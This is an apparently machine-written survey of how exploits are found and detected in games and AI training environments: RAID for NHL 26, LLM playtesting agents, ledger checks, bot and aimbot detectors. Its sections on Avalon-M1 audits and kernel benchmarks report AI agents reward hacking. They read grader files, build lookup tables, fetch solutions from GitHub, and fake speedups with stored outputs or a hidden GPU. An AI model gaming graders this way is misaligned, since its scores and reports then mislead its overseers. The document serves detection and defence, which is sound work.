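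PSRO also used to produce neural networks that nobody could read, so an operator who learned that a network beat the current metagame would still have to watch it play to work out how. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write each reply as a commented program instead. They tested the programs in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written opponents, including bots that always play rock and past competition winners that predict the other player's habits.

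The most robust version used an evolutionary search to improve its programs. It lost an average of about 25 points to whichever opponent did best against it, while standard PSRO with neural networks lost about 423. The 25-point average varied a lot between runs, and an opponent outside the 43 might do more damage. Even so, a designer can read a program and see which rule it exploits, which is most of what they need to start a repair.

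### Searching with learning agents

When strategies depend on exact movements and timing, as in a sports game or a shooter, even a long list of named strategies would miss most of what players can do. The operator can instead train agents in the environment by rewarding them for success. The agents don't know how the designers meant the game to be played, which can help them find strategies the designers didn't intend.

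Electronic Arts has worked on this problem for several years. For *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) built a small test map with a wall that looked solid but that players could walk through. A scripted agent, which followed a map of permitted routes, went round the wall every time, but a learning agent soon found the shortcut and used it. On the researchers' machines, the agents took about 30,000 actions a second, roughly as many as 3,000 human players would. That speed narrows the gap in playing time between testers and the public.

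An agent that finds an exploit tends to keep using it, so a single search can miss others. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem at Electronic Arts on a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The researchers trained 20 agents independently, each from a different random start, to find overly easy ways to beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper. Nine settled on a snapshot from the left of the goal, and the other eleven on a backhand shot from the right. A developer using this method would have to fix both exploits and retrain the agents to find any others.

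Their method, RAID, avoids the wait by taking away the reward for anything an earlier agent has found:

1. Train an agent to score until it succeeds 90 per cent of the time or stops improving.
2. Let its best version score 100 goals, and record the most common type of shot and the average position it came from.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10 per cent of its attempts.
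4. Train a new agent from scratch, with no reward for goals that resemble anything on the list. A goal counts as similar if it uses the same type of shot from within two metres of the recorded position.
5. Repeat until new agents rarely find anything that works.

The agents used the same controls as human players, and the researchers limited how often the agents could act and how sharply they could move the sticks. Without those limits, many of the problems they found might have required reflexes that no human player has.

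RAID ran on one PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. A run of 10 rounds took 14 hours and a run of 30 took 48. In the longer run, 19 of the 30 agents found a strategy that passed the 10 per cent test, including all of the first 10. Only three of the last 11 did, so the researchers stopped there.

When Fuchs and colleagues first showed RAID's results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. RAID had searched an outdated version of the game that still contained these exploits. The matches are good evidence that RAID finds the kind of exploit testers care about, but weaker evidence that it could replace testers, because the researchers don't say how many of the testers' exploits RAID missed. They also don't say which six strategies matched, to avoid helping players cheat.

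RAID is also a poor way to check whether a fix worked. Its two runs produced similar lists, but each contained strategies that the other lacked, so an exploit may be missing from a later run by chance. Rerunning the old agent is unreliable too, since a slight change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make it fail even if a person could still score. Testers have to reproduce the exploit by hand to see whether it still works.

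### Agents that play from instructions

Game studios can now also use ordinary language models as testers, without training them. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes Buddy, a system from Riot Games that plays a role-playing game through commands such as "talk to this character" and files a report when something seems wrong. With a small model, Buddy finished the main quest for a median cost of $0.69, though the researchers left combat out of these runs.

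They then planted 48 defects in the game's quests. Some were balance problems, such as a necessary item that appeared 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48, as well as at least ten real defects that nobody had planted.

*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) applied a similar idea to online role-playing games with many players. Its system, TITAN, found 15 bugs, while the best earlier automated method found 9. Studios have put TITAN into eight testing pipelines.

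Unlike RAID, these agents try to finish a task and report whatever gets in the way. They should therefore be good at finding broken quests but less good at finding exploits, which usually help the player. Instructions can change how they play. Maniar and Banatt found that Buddy took quite different routes through the game when told to seek conflict than when told to avoid it, and an operator could likewise tell an agent to get as rich as possible.

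Buddy can also turn a successful playthrough into a script that runs on later versions of the game without a language model. One such script finished the game in under eight minutes. A script like this could test the fix for an exploit after every patch if the exploit is made of ordinary steps, such as buying and selling in Habitat. It would probably work less well for a hockey shot that depends on exact timing.

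### What audits found in AI training environments

Training environments for AI agents also have unintended strategies, and their operators now have figures for how common the problem is. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in groups of up to nine agents that shared one reward. They used 147 environments, with tasks ranging from software and science to finance and games, and audited them before and during training.

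The team examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They checked for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or downloading from a code-hosting site. They also checked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which often means the agents have found a fixed answer that scores well. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt whatever the agents had submitted and checked what it really did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

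They merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Many dealt with crashes, broken tasks and other ordinary faults, so there were fewer exploits than fixes. The table covers the flaws that let agents earn reward without doing the work. An environment can appear in more than one row.

| Flaw | Typical form | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback or error messages contain the answer or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
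| Easy constant answers | "Always fail" or a copy of the input earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program that agents should write from scratch runs an existing tool | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The solution is still in the project's history or online | 14 |
| Badly designed rewards | Reward rises with the number of actions, or passive play does as well as active play | 11 |
| Lookup tables | The submission stores the right outputs for the public test cases | 2 |

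In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler. The designers expected lookup tables, so they graded each submission on altered copies of the test programs, but the alterations only changed names and spacing. One agent used an existing compiler to get the correct outputs, then built a lookup table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. The researchers then changed the programs in ways the table did not ignore, such as rewriting constants and adding brackets, and it failed on 98.6 per cent of them.

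Fixes did not always end the problem. In one set of software tasks, agents had found the solution in the project's history. After the team removed it, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the code from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

The team could have caught some of these flaws with a calculation. In one environment, agents had to classify cryptographic test cases as valid or invalid. The grader multiplied the pass rate on valid cases by the pass rate on invalid ones, so an agent that always answered "valid" would score 1 × 0 = 0. An agent that guessed at random would score 0.5 × 0.5, a quarter of the marks. The researchers estimated that a guesser would get about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a real but partial solution.

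One proposed remedy for graders that reward constant answers or guessing is Youden's J, which adds the pass rates on valid and invalid cases and subtracts 1. Both strategies then score zero, since always answering "valid" gives 1 + 0 − 1 and guessing gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1. An operator can test a grader on constant, empty and random answers in minutes, before any agent arrives. Sixteen of the 147 environments needed fixes for constant answers, which suggests that few designers run this test.

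Other flaws appeared only when agents tried to earn reward. Zarov and colleagues call the trained model "the most thorough auditor" and write that many kinds of flaw appeared first in its sessions, not in code reviews. By then, however, the model has already received reward for using them. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that learned to exploit such flaws in coding tasks later misbehaved more widely, including by sabotage. An operator could reduce that risk by first training a disposable model in the environment, auditing its sessions, and fixing the flaws before the real training starts.

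### Similarity, collusion and human judgement

RAID depends on a handwritten definition of similarity. The NHL developers, who know which goals feel alike, chose the criteria, which were a distance of two metres and the type of shot. When agents began to score without shooting, the first version of the program did not record it because nobody had thought of a goal without a shot. Another agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than two metres from the average position, so later agents could still earn reward for them.

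Telling strategies apart would be harder in a game economy. If two trading loops count as different whenever they use different goods, the search might return Habitat's pawn-shop loop once for every item on sale. If any profit at the pawn shop counts as the same strategy, the search would miss an unrelated bug in the same shop after finding the first loop. Fuchs and colleagues leave multiplayer games and agents that act by writing text to future work.

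RAID also uses one attacker at a time, so it cannot find exploits that need a partner. In StarCraft's win trading, losing on purpose helps a player only if the other player later loses in return. An agent that trains alone against honest opponents gets nothing back for its losses, so it learns not to lose on purpose. Exploitability misses these exploits too, because it measures what one player gains by switching strategies while everyone else keeps theirs. To look for collusion, an operator has to train two or more agents with a pooled reward and see whether they do better together than apart.

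The agents in Avalon-M1 shared a reward, so those audits covered teams working against a grader but not rivals who secretly cooperate. There is some evidence from computer security that teams matter. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single agent broke into software through publicly known flaws. In a follow-up, teams of agents that shared information broke in through unpublished flaws. The tasks were different, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from teamwork.

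A person still has to judge each find. RAID's output is a list of ways to score often, and some of them may be good hockey. Designers may also have wanted a strategy that dominates a payoff table to be strong, so whether it counts as an exploit depends on what they intended. Automatic rules can also block honest work, as some of the checks in Zarov and colleagues' environments did. With RAID, a tester who decides that a shot is fair can add it to the list before the next run, and the agents will get no reward for finding it again.

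## Detecting exploits from records of goods and money

Some exploits will get past testing, and the operator then has to find them in the environment's records. If the environment has goods or money, this is largely bookkeeping, like checking a shop's stock against its invoices. The server has to log transfers when they happen, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

### What to record

To make an economy auditable, the operator logs every event that creates, destroys or moves goods or money. Each entry needs the item, the quantity, the time, the accounts on both sides and the rule behind the event, such as a reward for killing a monster. The operator can then test an accounting identity, which is an equation that must hold if the records are complete and the code works:

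closing stock = opening stock + created − destroyed

Transfers don't appear in the equation because they add to one account what they take from another. The closing stock should come from a direct count of what the accounts hold. If the operator calculates it from the log instead, the two sides will always match, even when a bug has created goods without logging them.

The measured total of money in a game depends on which holdings are counted. SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026), about an online space game for AI agents, gives a total of 179.9 million credits in wallets, storage and escrow, which holds the money for open orders. A day earlier, SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026) had put the credits in circulation at 28.8 million. Neither post explains the difference, but the lower figure may have covered only wallets. An alarm that compared the two figures would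 have reported a sixfold rise overnight. A count of wallets would also have missed most of what the game's automated station managers owned at one point, when they had put 80 per cent of their assets into buy orders.

Transfers also need to be atomic, meaning the server completes every part of a transfer or none of it. If the server gives an item to the buyer and crashes before taking it from the seller, both have a copy. SpaceMolt's developers fixed atomicity problems, among others, after a security audit on the game's fourth day.

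Even a complete log may not show who holds the proceeds of an exploit. In *VGSummit2007*, Koster (2007) describes a player who receives 100 coins of dirty money, adds them to a larger balance and pays 500 to a second player. The second pays 20 to a third, who pays 5 to a fourth. Nobody can tell whether those last 5 coins are dirty. Serial numbers on every coin would show this, but a busy game might have trillions of units of currency, too many for an affordable database. Operators therefore end up treating whole accounts as tainted. Rare items are easier to number and follow.

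### Comparing output with inputs

A stock count alone might not expose a fault like the one in EVE Online's starbases, because the log could record the free goods as ordinary production. Production accounting adds another check by comparing what a process made with the most its recorded inputs could have made.

Suppose a reactor turns 100 units of material A into 200 units of material B each hour. In one day, the log shows that the reactors together consumed 240,000 units of A. They should have made at most 480,000 units of B, but 552,000 appeared. A single reactor makes 200 × 24 = 4,800 units a day, so the surplus of 72,000 equals the output of 15 reactors running all day without consuming any A.

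The operator should rule out timing as the cause of the surplus before raising an alarm. If each batch arrives an hour after its inputs go in, as in EVE, the day's output includes a batch that the reactors started the day before. Judging by the inputs, about 100 reactors were running at midnight, so that batch would be about 20,000 units, far less than the surplus. Timing errors also don't build up from day to day, whereas 15 bugged reactors would add another 72,000 units every day and reach 504,000 in a week.

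A check on totals can still miss the exploit. If honest players lost 72,000 units of B that day because their silos were full, recorded output would fall to exactly 480,000 and the totals would seem to balance. Running the same check on each reactor avoids this, because it finds any reactor that delivers goods without using inputs, however much the others waste. CCP already had the data for such a check in 2008.

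Whoever writes the check should work from the recipe's design and not reuse the production code. An audit of EVE's starbases that used the game's own list of reactors to process would have skipped the bugged reactors too.

### Prices, volumes and sudden wealth

Two other alarms need less knowledge of how the environment works. One detects unusual prices or volumes, and the other detects players who suddenly become rich.

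A price or volume alarm compares each item with its own recent past, so it can work even when the log has gaps. Shea (2006) describes an accident in the role-playing game EverQuest, where a vendor meant for beta testers appeared on the live servers after a routine patch in January 2006. The vendor sold unlimited rare crafting materials at very low prices, and players bought as much as they could carry. An accounting identity would still have held, because the vendor was a permitted source of goods, but a volume alarm would have detected the unusual number of purchases almost at once.

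This alarm misses goods that never reach the market, and it can miss an exploit that grows slowly because it adapts to the change. It also goes off without an exploit, such as when players speculate before a patch. In SpaceMolt, a large spike in sell orders came from the developers' own station managers, which were dumping goods that nobody wanted.

Price and volume alarms work poorly on market-wide totals. In 2008, players traded between 2.5 and 3 trillion ISK a day on EVE's market, according to CCP Lilith. If the exploiters had made all their goods, worth an estimated 6.7 trillion ISK, in the last six months of the year and sold them all on the market, they would have added about 36 billion a day. That is hard to notice when daily trade ranges over 500 billion. But the exploit may have accounted for about a third of the trade in ferrogel. It would be much easier to see in a record of ferrogel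 trade alone, which excludes fluctuations in every other item.

CCP found a clearer signal when it separated the ferrogel trades of the ten biggest exploiters from everyone else's. The exploiters' trade grew more slowly than the market until June 2008, then rose sharply. CCP could make this comparison only after it had identified the exploiters, but an operator can track the largest sellers' share of each item without suspecting anyone. This produces more false alarms. If an operator checks 5,000 items a day and each has a one in 1,000 chance of crossing the alarm threshold by luck, staff will have about five false alarms to investigate every day.

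Totals do reveal an exploit when it is large enough. In August 2005, a duplication exploit increased the money supply of EverQuest II by a fifth in about 24 hours. This set off Sony's alarms, and the company removed most of the duplicated currency within days, according to Slashdot's *crackers slam eq2 economy* (2005), which quotes a GameSpot report. A commenter on the page claimed that players had noticed the fault months earlier. If so, the alarms missed the exploit until many people were using it.

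An alarm for individual wealth needs only a list of balances. It can catch a player whose gains are too small to show up in any total, without the operator knowing how the player made the money. It is weaker against people who spread their gains over several accounts or turn them into goods. EVE's exploiters bought expensive items and traded in valuable minerals to hide what they were doing.

Honest players can also get rich suddenly. One agent in SpaceMolt completed a quest that needed rare materials from five empires, gained a monopoly on dark matter and became the third-richest player. The richest tenth of players already held about 90 per cent of the wealth, so a large balance was not suspicious in itself. A better test is probably how fast a balance grows compared with the best ordinary way to earn money.

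### The arbitrage in Habitat

Habitat's operators had an alarm for the money supply and a record of the richest players, and both picked up the pawn-shop loop. Chip Morningstar and F. Randall Farmer, who built the world, tell the story in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*. New players started with 2,000 tokens, the local currency, and received 100 more on each day they logged in. Vending machines sold goods, and pawn machines bought them back, normally for less. To make trade more interesting, the builders let each vending machine have its own prices. By mistake, they set two of those prices too low:

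| Item | Vending machine price | Pawn machine price | Profit on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doll | 75 tokens | 100 tokens | 25 tokens |
| Crystal ball | 18,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |

The two vending machines stood across town from each other. A few players spent all their money on dolls, carried them across town to pawn, and went back for more. A player who started with 2,000 tokens could buy 26 dolls and make 650 tokens on the first trip. With no limit on what they could carry, that player would have enough for a crystal ball after eight trips and more than 100,000 tokens after twelve. In practice, the trips took many hours, and the players bought boxes to carry the goods. At least three of them finished with between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens each, according to a 1988 paper that Farmer found in an old archive and republished in *Recovering a Lost Document* (2026).

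The two accounts differ on how the operators noticed the extra money. Morningstar and Farmer write that the next morning's daily database report showed that the money supply had quintupled. The operators suspected a software bug, wondered why nobody had reported one, and then found the enormous bank balances. In the 1988 paper, Farmer remembers looking first at the record for most tokens. Neither record showed where the money had come from. The operators wrote to the two richest players, who refused to explain until the operators pleaded with them.

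The operators corrected the prices and let the players keep their tokens, which the players used to fund treasure hunts that many others enjoyed. The player who had thought up the scheme later ran for sheriff. At a public debate, Farmer asked about the candidate's unusual campaign funds, but the candidate won by a landslide.

The alarm for the money supply worked so well partly because Habitat had so few players. In a world with the planned 20,000 inhabitants, each holding just the starting 2,000 tokens, three players gaining 500,000 tokens each would have raised the money supply by less than 4 per cent. Those three would still have stood out just as much on the list of the richest players.

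### Strategies that break no identity

Habitat's books would have balanced all night, because the rules allowed every purchase and sale. Checking an accounting identity can reveal goods that appeared outside the rules, but not rules that let players gain too much.

In November 2026, players of World of Warcraft: Forever repeatedly ran the dungeon Blackmaw Hold for very expensive drops, according to GamesRadar+'s *WoW Forever economy takes a hit*. Players called it a farm worth more than 100 gold an hour, and some became very rich before Blizzard weakened it. If these were ordinary drops, a ledger would have recorded them as properly created goods, however often players repeated the dungeon.

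Operators have a better chance of catching such strategies if they break the ledger down by source. In Habitat, they could have subtracted what the vending machines charged for dolls from what the pawn machines paid for them. The result should have been negative, since pawn machines are meant to buy at a discount, but every doll added 25 tokens to the economy. In a game like World of Warcraft, operators could compare the hourly income from each dungeon. These figures depend on what the designers expected players to earn, so a high one is only a reason to look more closely. A ledger doesn't help detect strategies like Magic's Oko decks, which win games without creating any goods or money.

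### Balancing the books for AI agents

Operators of AI environments can run similar checks on other quantities:

| Quantity | What should match | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The usage recorded for each agent adds up to the total on the provider's bill | An agent is using resources that nobody assigned to it |
| Credits | Closing balances equal opening balances plus credits issued minus credits withdrawn | A payment went through twice, or a bug created credits |
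| Accepted submissions | Each acceptance has one submission and one completed grading run | An agent has bypassed the grader |
| Score | Total reward equals the points due for accepted submissions | The system has paid for the same work twice |

Recent systems for agents supply parts of this bookkeeping. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a system that logs each successful call to a language model and deducts the user's credits in one atomic transaction. It also keeps old prices so an auditor can recalculate past charges. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a way to trace costs when agents delegate work. If agent A delegates a task to B and B passes part of it to C, the record of C's usage leads back to the person or company that runs A.

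Agent marketplaces don't always have records of goods and money in a usable form. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examines Agentverse, a platform with a payment protocol and a basic marketplace. It finds no dashboard where agents' developers can see their earnings and transaction history, and rates this gap as high severity.

Records of payments and usage can show that somebody paid for an agent's work, but not that the work was any good. For that, the operator needs something like production accounting, and the closest match is in tests where agents try to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a graphics processor. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task:

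minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

In one example, a kernel has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the processor's 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so the kernel needs at least that long. If an agent submits a kernel that seems to finish in 0.02 milliseconds, either the measurement or the calculated limit must be wrong.

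Lin and colleagues treat such a result as an "audit signal" and inspect both the kernel and the limit. They don't assume cheating, because they calculate the limit from the size of the data alone, and an honest kernel might beat it by, for example, taking advantage of repeated values. They flagged 14.5 per cent of agents' submissions for reward hacking using the time limit and several other checks, so that figure does not measure how much the limit catches on its own.

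Impossibly large speedups often come from programs that return stored answers. In early runs described in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents reported speedups of more than 1,000 times, and a kernel could pass the tests by returning a saved output. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) describes a program that seemed to run 5,309 times faster because it reused a saved result, but was 20 times faster on new inputs.

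Checking reported times against the hardware minimum doesn't catch a fake time that stays above it. If the ordinary program takes 100 microseconds and the minimum is 50, a fake time of 60 looks like an excellent honest result. The check also fails if an agent uses a resource that the operator doesn't record. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, two programs in a test of ordinary processors secretly ran their calculations on a graphics processor. The benchmark now hides the graphics processor during those tests. *CANN Bench* (2026) is stricter and gives credit only if the evaluator can validate the output and trace the measured time to the submitted kernel.

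Most tasks for AI agents have no fixed recipe like the reactor's. For instance, no formula gives the number of tokens an agent needs to write a working program. An operator can still compare the compute used for each accepted submission and look at any that took a tenth of the usual amount, although the agent may simply have found a better method. Checking that the points add up is even less useful. The lookup table that beat Avalon-M1's compiler task would have passed this check, because the grader had awarded every point.

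## Detecting bots and colluding accounts from behaviour

A bot is a program that plays a game in place of a person. A ledger won't reveal a bot that earns coins only by killing monsters, and the bot may not look rich either. Lee, Woo and colleagues found in *You Are a Game Bot!* (2016) that banned accounts in three role-playing games popular in South Korea played longer than other accounts but held fewer assets. The bots had sent what they earned to other characters to be sold.

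Many of these accounts belong to gold farmers, who collect game money or goods to sell for real money. In the game Aion, the average farming group on one server had 83 characters, and the largest monthly takings were worth about $107,000. To find such groups, an operator has to look at how accounts behave and whom they interact with.

### Repetition in what an account does

Bots tend to repeat themselves. Lee and colleagues measured this with a score that doesn't depend on any one game's maps or quests:

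1. Divide an account's week into five-minute windows, and count each type of event, such as a kill or a trade, in each window.
2. Treat the counts for each window as a vector, and calculate the cosine of the angle between it and a vector of ones. The cosine is 1 if every type of event is equally common, and lower if a few types dominate.
3. Calculate σ, the standard deviation of the cosines over the week.
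4. Calculate the self-similarity, H = 1 − σ/2.

Suppose a game logs only kills, pickups and trades. A bot that makes ten kills and ten pickups in every window always gets a cosine of 0.82, so σ is 0 and H is 1. A person might do the same in one window, make five trades in the next, and make two kills, three pickups and two trades in the third. The cosines would be 0.82, 0.58 and 0.98, which gives an H of about 0.92. The score takes little computation, but it is crude, because an account that switched from ten kills per window to ten trades would get the same cosine throughout.

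An account that does almost nothing can also score high, so the researchers added 13 other features, including playing time and the number of trades. They then used the features in logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to estimate the probability that an account was a bot.

Game masters, the staff who police the game and can watch characters while invisible, labelled each character as a bot or a human. At least two of them judged each character independently, and the researchers kept only the characters on which the game masters agreed. The table reports AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human. Guessing would give 0.5.

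| Game | Bots / humans tested | AUC, self-similarity alone | AUC, with other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | 128 / 149 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Aion | 186 / 160 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Blade & Soul | 131 / 129 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The test was easier than real use because it left out the characters that game masters disagreed about. AUC isn't an error rate, and the researchers don't report what share of honest players the system flagged at the ban threshold. NCSOFT, the games' publisher, used the system to block more than 15,000 bot users.

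The system's main weakness was bots that played for only a short time. On one new server, many bots averaged less than ten hours a week, compared with about 160 for a typical bot. The researchers estimated that a bot in Lineage normally needed about 30 hours a week to cover its subscription, but game money on the new server sold for at least ten times the usual price.

Repetition is less useful for detection in a competitive game like League of Legends, where players care more about rank than about gathering goods. *You Are Not My Teammate* (Lee and Kim, 2026) instead compares an account's recent play with its history. The method could distinguish play within one account from play across different accounts, so a sudden change may mean that someone else has taken over the account.

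### Whom an account deals with

Gold farmers have to move their goods to buyers, which leaves a record of transfers. Lee and colleagues found that banned accounts often formed a star-shaped trading network, with many characters sending items to one collector, while other players mostly traded with a few partners.

EverQuest II also recorded the permissions players gave others to enter their virtual houses and, at the highest level of access, to take things away. *Trust Amongst Rogues?*, by Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues, treats these permissions as a sign of trust. Its data covered 12,667 accounts on one server from January to September 2006. Sony had banned 151 of the accounts for gold farming. The paper uses "affiliates" for unbanned players who had given permission to a farmer or received it from one.

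Farmers had an average of 1.82 contacts, affiliates 4.03 and everyone else 2.73. An average of 0.29 of a farmer's 1.82 contacts were other farmers. Farmers made up 1.2 per cent of accounts, so the figure would have been about 0.02 if they had chosen contacts at random. This comparison is rough, because one account can have several characters, but it suggests that farmers dealt with each other far more than chance would predict. The researchers instead took the 0.29 figure as a sign that farmers avoided trusting each other. Another reported finding, that farmers gave no permissions to players outside the affiliate group, is true by definition.

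Affiliates may be farmers Sony missed, go-betweens, or honest friends. The study gives no error rate for treating them as suspects. The Escapist reports that other research compared a farming network in the same game with a Canadian drug-trafficking ring and found a similar pattern, in which well-connected members dealt mainly with poorly connected ones. The similarity makes the pattern more believable, but it doesn't show how many honest traders also fit the pattern.

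A sale for real money can look like a gift because the payment happens outside the game. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018) searched a trading network for groups that seemed to be making such sales, then checked its estimate of the market against data from two real-money trading websites. To identify whole groups of farmers, *Crime Scene Reconstruction* (2017) combined trading records with information about the physical networks the farmers used.

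Farming groups also often hunt together. *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes BotTRep, a system that uses no labels and looks for characters that move together. *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that doesn't need graphics cards. In this version, the game logs each character's position once a minute. A model learns which areas players tend to visit one after another, so it treats two places linked by a teleport as close. The system then looks for groups of at least four characters with very similar movements, since one person could hardly control four by hand for long.

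The researchers tested it on about 45,000 players in each of two games. On the strictest setting it grouped 1,829 characters in one game and 1,966 in the other, and the company's own criteria confirmed 91 and 85 per cent of the groups as bots. A looser setting grouped about three times as many characters, but the confirmed shares fell to 84 and 80 per cent. The company almost always uses the strictest setting, because wrongful bans create more review work than the extra detections justify.

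Those confirmation rates are probably a little high. The confirmation criteria are secret, but they include how consistently the members of a group behave, which is close to what the system used to pick the groups. There is also no count of the bots the system missed.

### Learned classifiers and human juries

Shooting games have little trade to examine, and their typical cheat is the aimbot, a program that aims for the player. In a 2018 talk, Valve programmer John McDonald described VACnet, the company's system for finding aimbots in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. According to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, VACnet records how a player's aim moves from half a second before each shot to a quarter of a second after it, along with the weapon, the distance and the result.

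One shot is weak evidence, so VACnet uses 140 shots from eight rounds to estimate how likely a human juror would be to convict. The jurors are other players, who watch replays of suspected cheats. They convicted in 80 to 95 per cent of the cases VACnet submitted, compared with 15 to 30 per cent of those from player reports. Their verdicts then became training data for the model.

The conviction rate covers only the cases VACnet submitted, and reports of the talk give no figure for the cheats it missed. McDonald said that subtle cheats were still difficult. The jurors' verdicts also served as both the training labels and the test. If jurors tended to convict honest players with unusually good aim, VACnet would learn to submit such players, and the conviction rate would still be high.

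*XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) is a more recent system that detects cheats in Counter-Strike 2 from aim angles alone. It analyses the moments around each kill, because a cheat could fire pointless shots to confuse a detector but can't gain much without killing opponents. In data from 5,486 players, it caught up to 90.7 per cent of cheats and wrongly flagged 4.1 per cent of honest play. It also marks the suspicious moments in a match, so reviewers don't have to watch hours of replays.

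Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, is less optimistic. In *Vanguard x LoL*, mirageofpenguins, a member of its anti-cheat team, writes that the best models find only about 30 to 50 per cent of aimbots from the inputs a server receives. The games and data differ, but the gap may also be partly due to how many false alarms each team will accept.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 0.5 per cent of a game's 1,000,000 accounts are cheating, and a detector flags 95 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the honest accounts. Most of its flags are still wrong, because honest accounts far outnumber cheating ones.

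| | Cheating accounts | Honest accounts | Cheats as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 995,000 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the detector | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |
| Also flagged by an independent check | 4,275 | about 498 | 90% |

The assumed rate of cheating is realistic. mirageofpenguins reports that as many as 1 in 15 League of Legends games in recent months contained a cheat or a bot. Each game has ten players, so if each affected game had one offender, that is about 0.7 per cent of players.

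At XGuardian's error rates, the same million accounts would produce 4,535 correct flags and 40,795 false ones, so only 10 per cent of the flags would be correct. XGuardian judges each match separately, so if its errors were independent, an honest player would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one false flag in 20 matches. The real figure is probably lower, because the false flags are likely to fall repeatedly on the same unusual players.

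The last row of the table assumes a fairly weak second check, which catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest players. It works well because it examines only the 14,700 accounts already flagged. The calculation is easier with odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of cheats flagged ÷ share of honest players flagged)

The odds of cheating start at 1 to 199. The first detector multiplies them by 95 and the second check by 18, which brings them to about 8.6 to 1. However, the second check also wrongly clears 475 real cheats.

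The multiplication is valid only if the two checks' errors are independent. Suppose the detector flags many honest players because their habits are very regular, and the second check also measures regularity. If the second check wrongly confirms half of the 9,950 false alarms, only 46 per cent of the final flags will be right.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, Son and Kim (2025) grouped characters that had gained levels at similar speeds, then used the language model GPT-4o to remove any that looked human. This cut the number of flagged characters by 34 to 46 per cent in three games, and those left in each group had more login details in common. But GPT-4o used the same levelling times as the first method, so both could wrongly flag an honest player who levels at a bot-like pace. Son and Kim also didn't measure how many of the removed characters were human.

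Trades are a better second check on movement. In the 2026 study, Kim and colleagues looked at groups whose members had bought items at abnormally high prices, which is a common way to transfer game money. In the first game, the account that received the most had taken payments from at least two members in 79 to 81 per cent of the groups, compared with 1 or 2 per cent of random groups. In the second game, this was true of 70 to 75 per cent of the groups, compared with 17 or 18 per cent of random groups.

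Operators can also choose how cautious to be when they combine tests. *Identifying MMORPG Bots* examined network traffic from Ragnarok Online for signs of bots, such as commands sent at unusually regular times. A cautious combination of its tests flagged no honest players in the data, while a more aggressive one caught more bots.

In many games a person makes the final decision on a ban, partly for legal reasons. Banned players sometimes sue, and the 2025 BotTRep paper warns that a company that can't explain why it thought an account was a bot can set a bad precedent, even if the ban was right. BotTRep therefore draws the movements of each group of accounts as rows of colours, so reviewers can quickly dismiss a group whose rows don't match.

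### What past bans leave out

Many detectors learn from accounts that staff have already banned, so they tend to find similar accounts. A gold-farmer hunter writing in The Escapist caught four accounts because they had all sent gold to the same character within a day, and that character's account shared a credit card with one of the four. The writer admitted that "maybe we're only catching the really dumb farmers". A model trained on those bans would learn to recognise careless farmers.

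A detector tested against past bans could also appear much better than it is. Suppose 5,000 accounts cheat, but staff have learned to recognise only the 2,000 that play all day. A detector that finds 95 per cent of those 2,000 and none of the others has found 38 per cent of the cheats. Its detection rate measured against past bans would be 95 per cent, and any new kind of cheat it caught would count as a false alarm.

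Reviewing randomly chosen accounts avoids this bias, but if 0.5 per cent of accounts cheat, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about five cheaters. Records from outside the game, such as those from the trading websites in *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, are another source of labels. Valve kept using player reports alongside VACnet, so jurors could convict players for new kinds of cheating that the model had missed, and the model could learn from those cases.

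### Adaptation and delayed bans

Cheat makers change their cheats once they learn what the operator can see. When Valve quietly introduced VACnet to a two-against-two mode, the conviction rate was 99 per cent for a while because, as McDonald put it, cheaters "didn't get the memo". Aimbot sellers have since started to offer "humanization", which adds random movements to make the aim look less mechanical.

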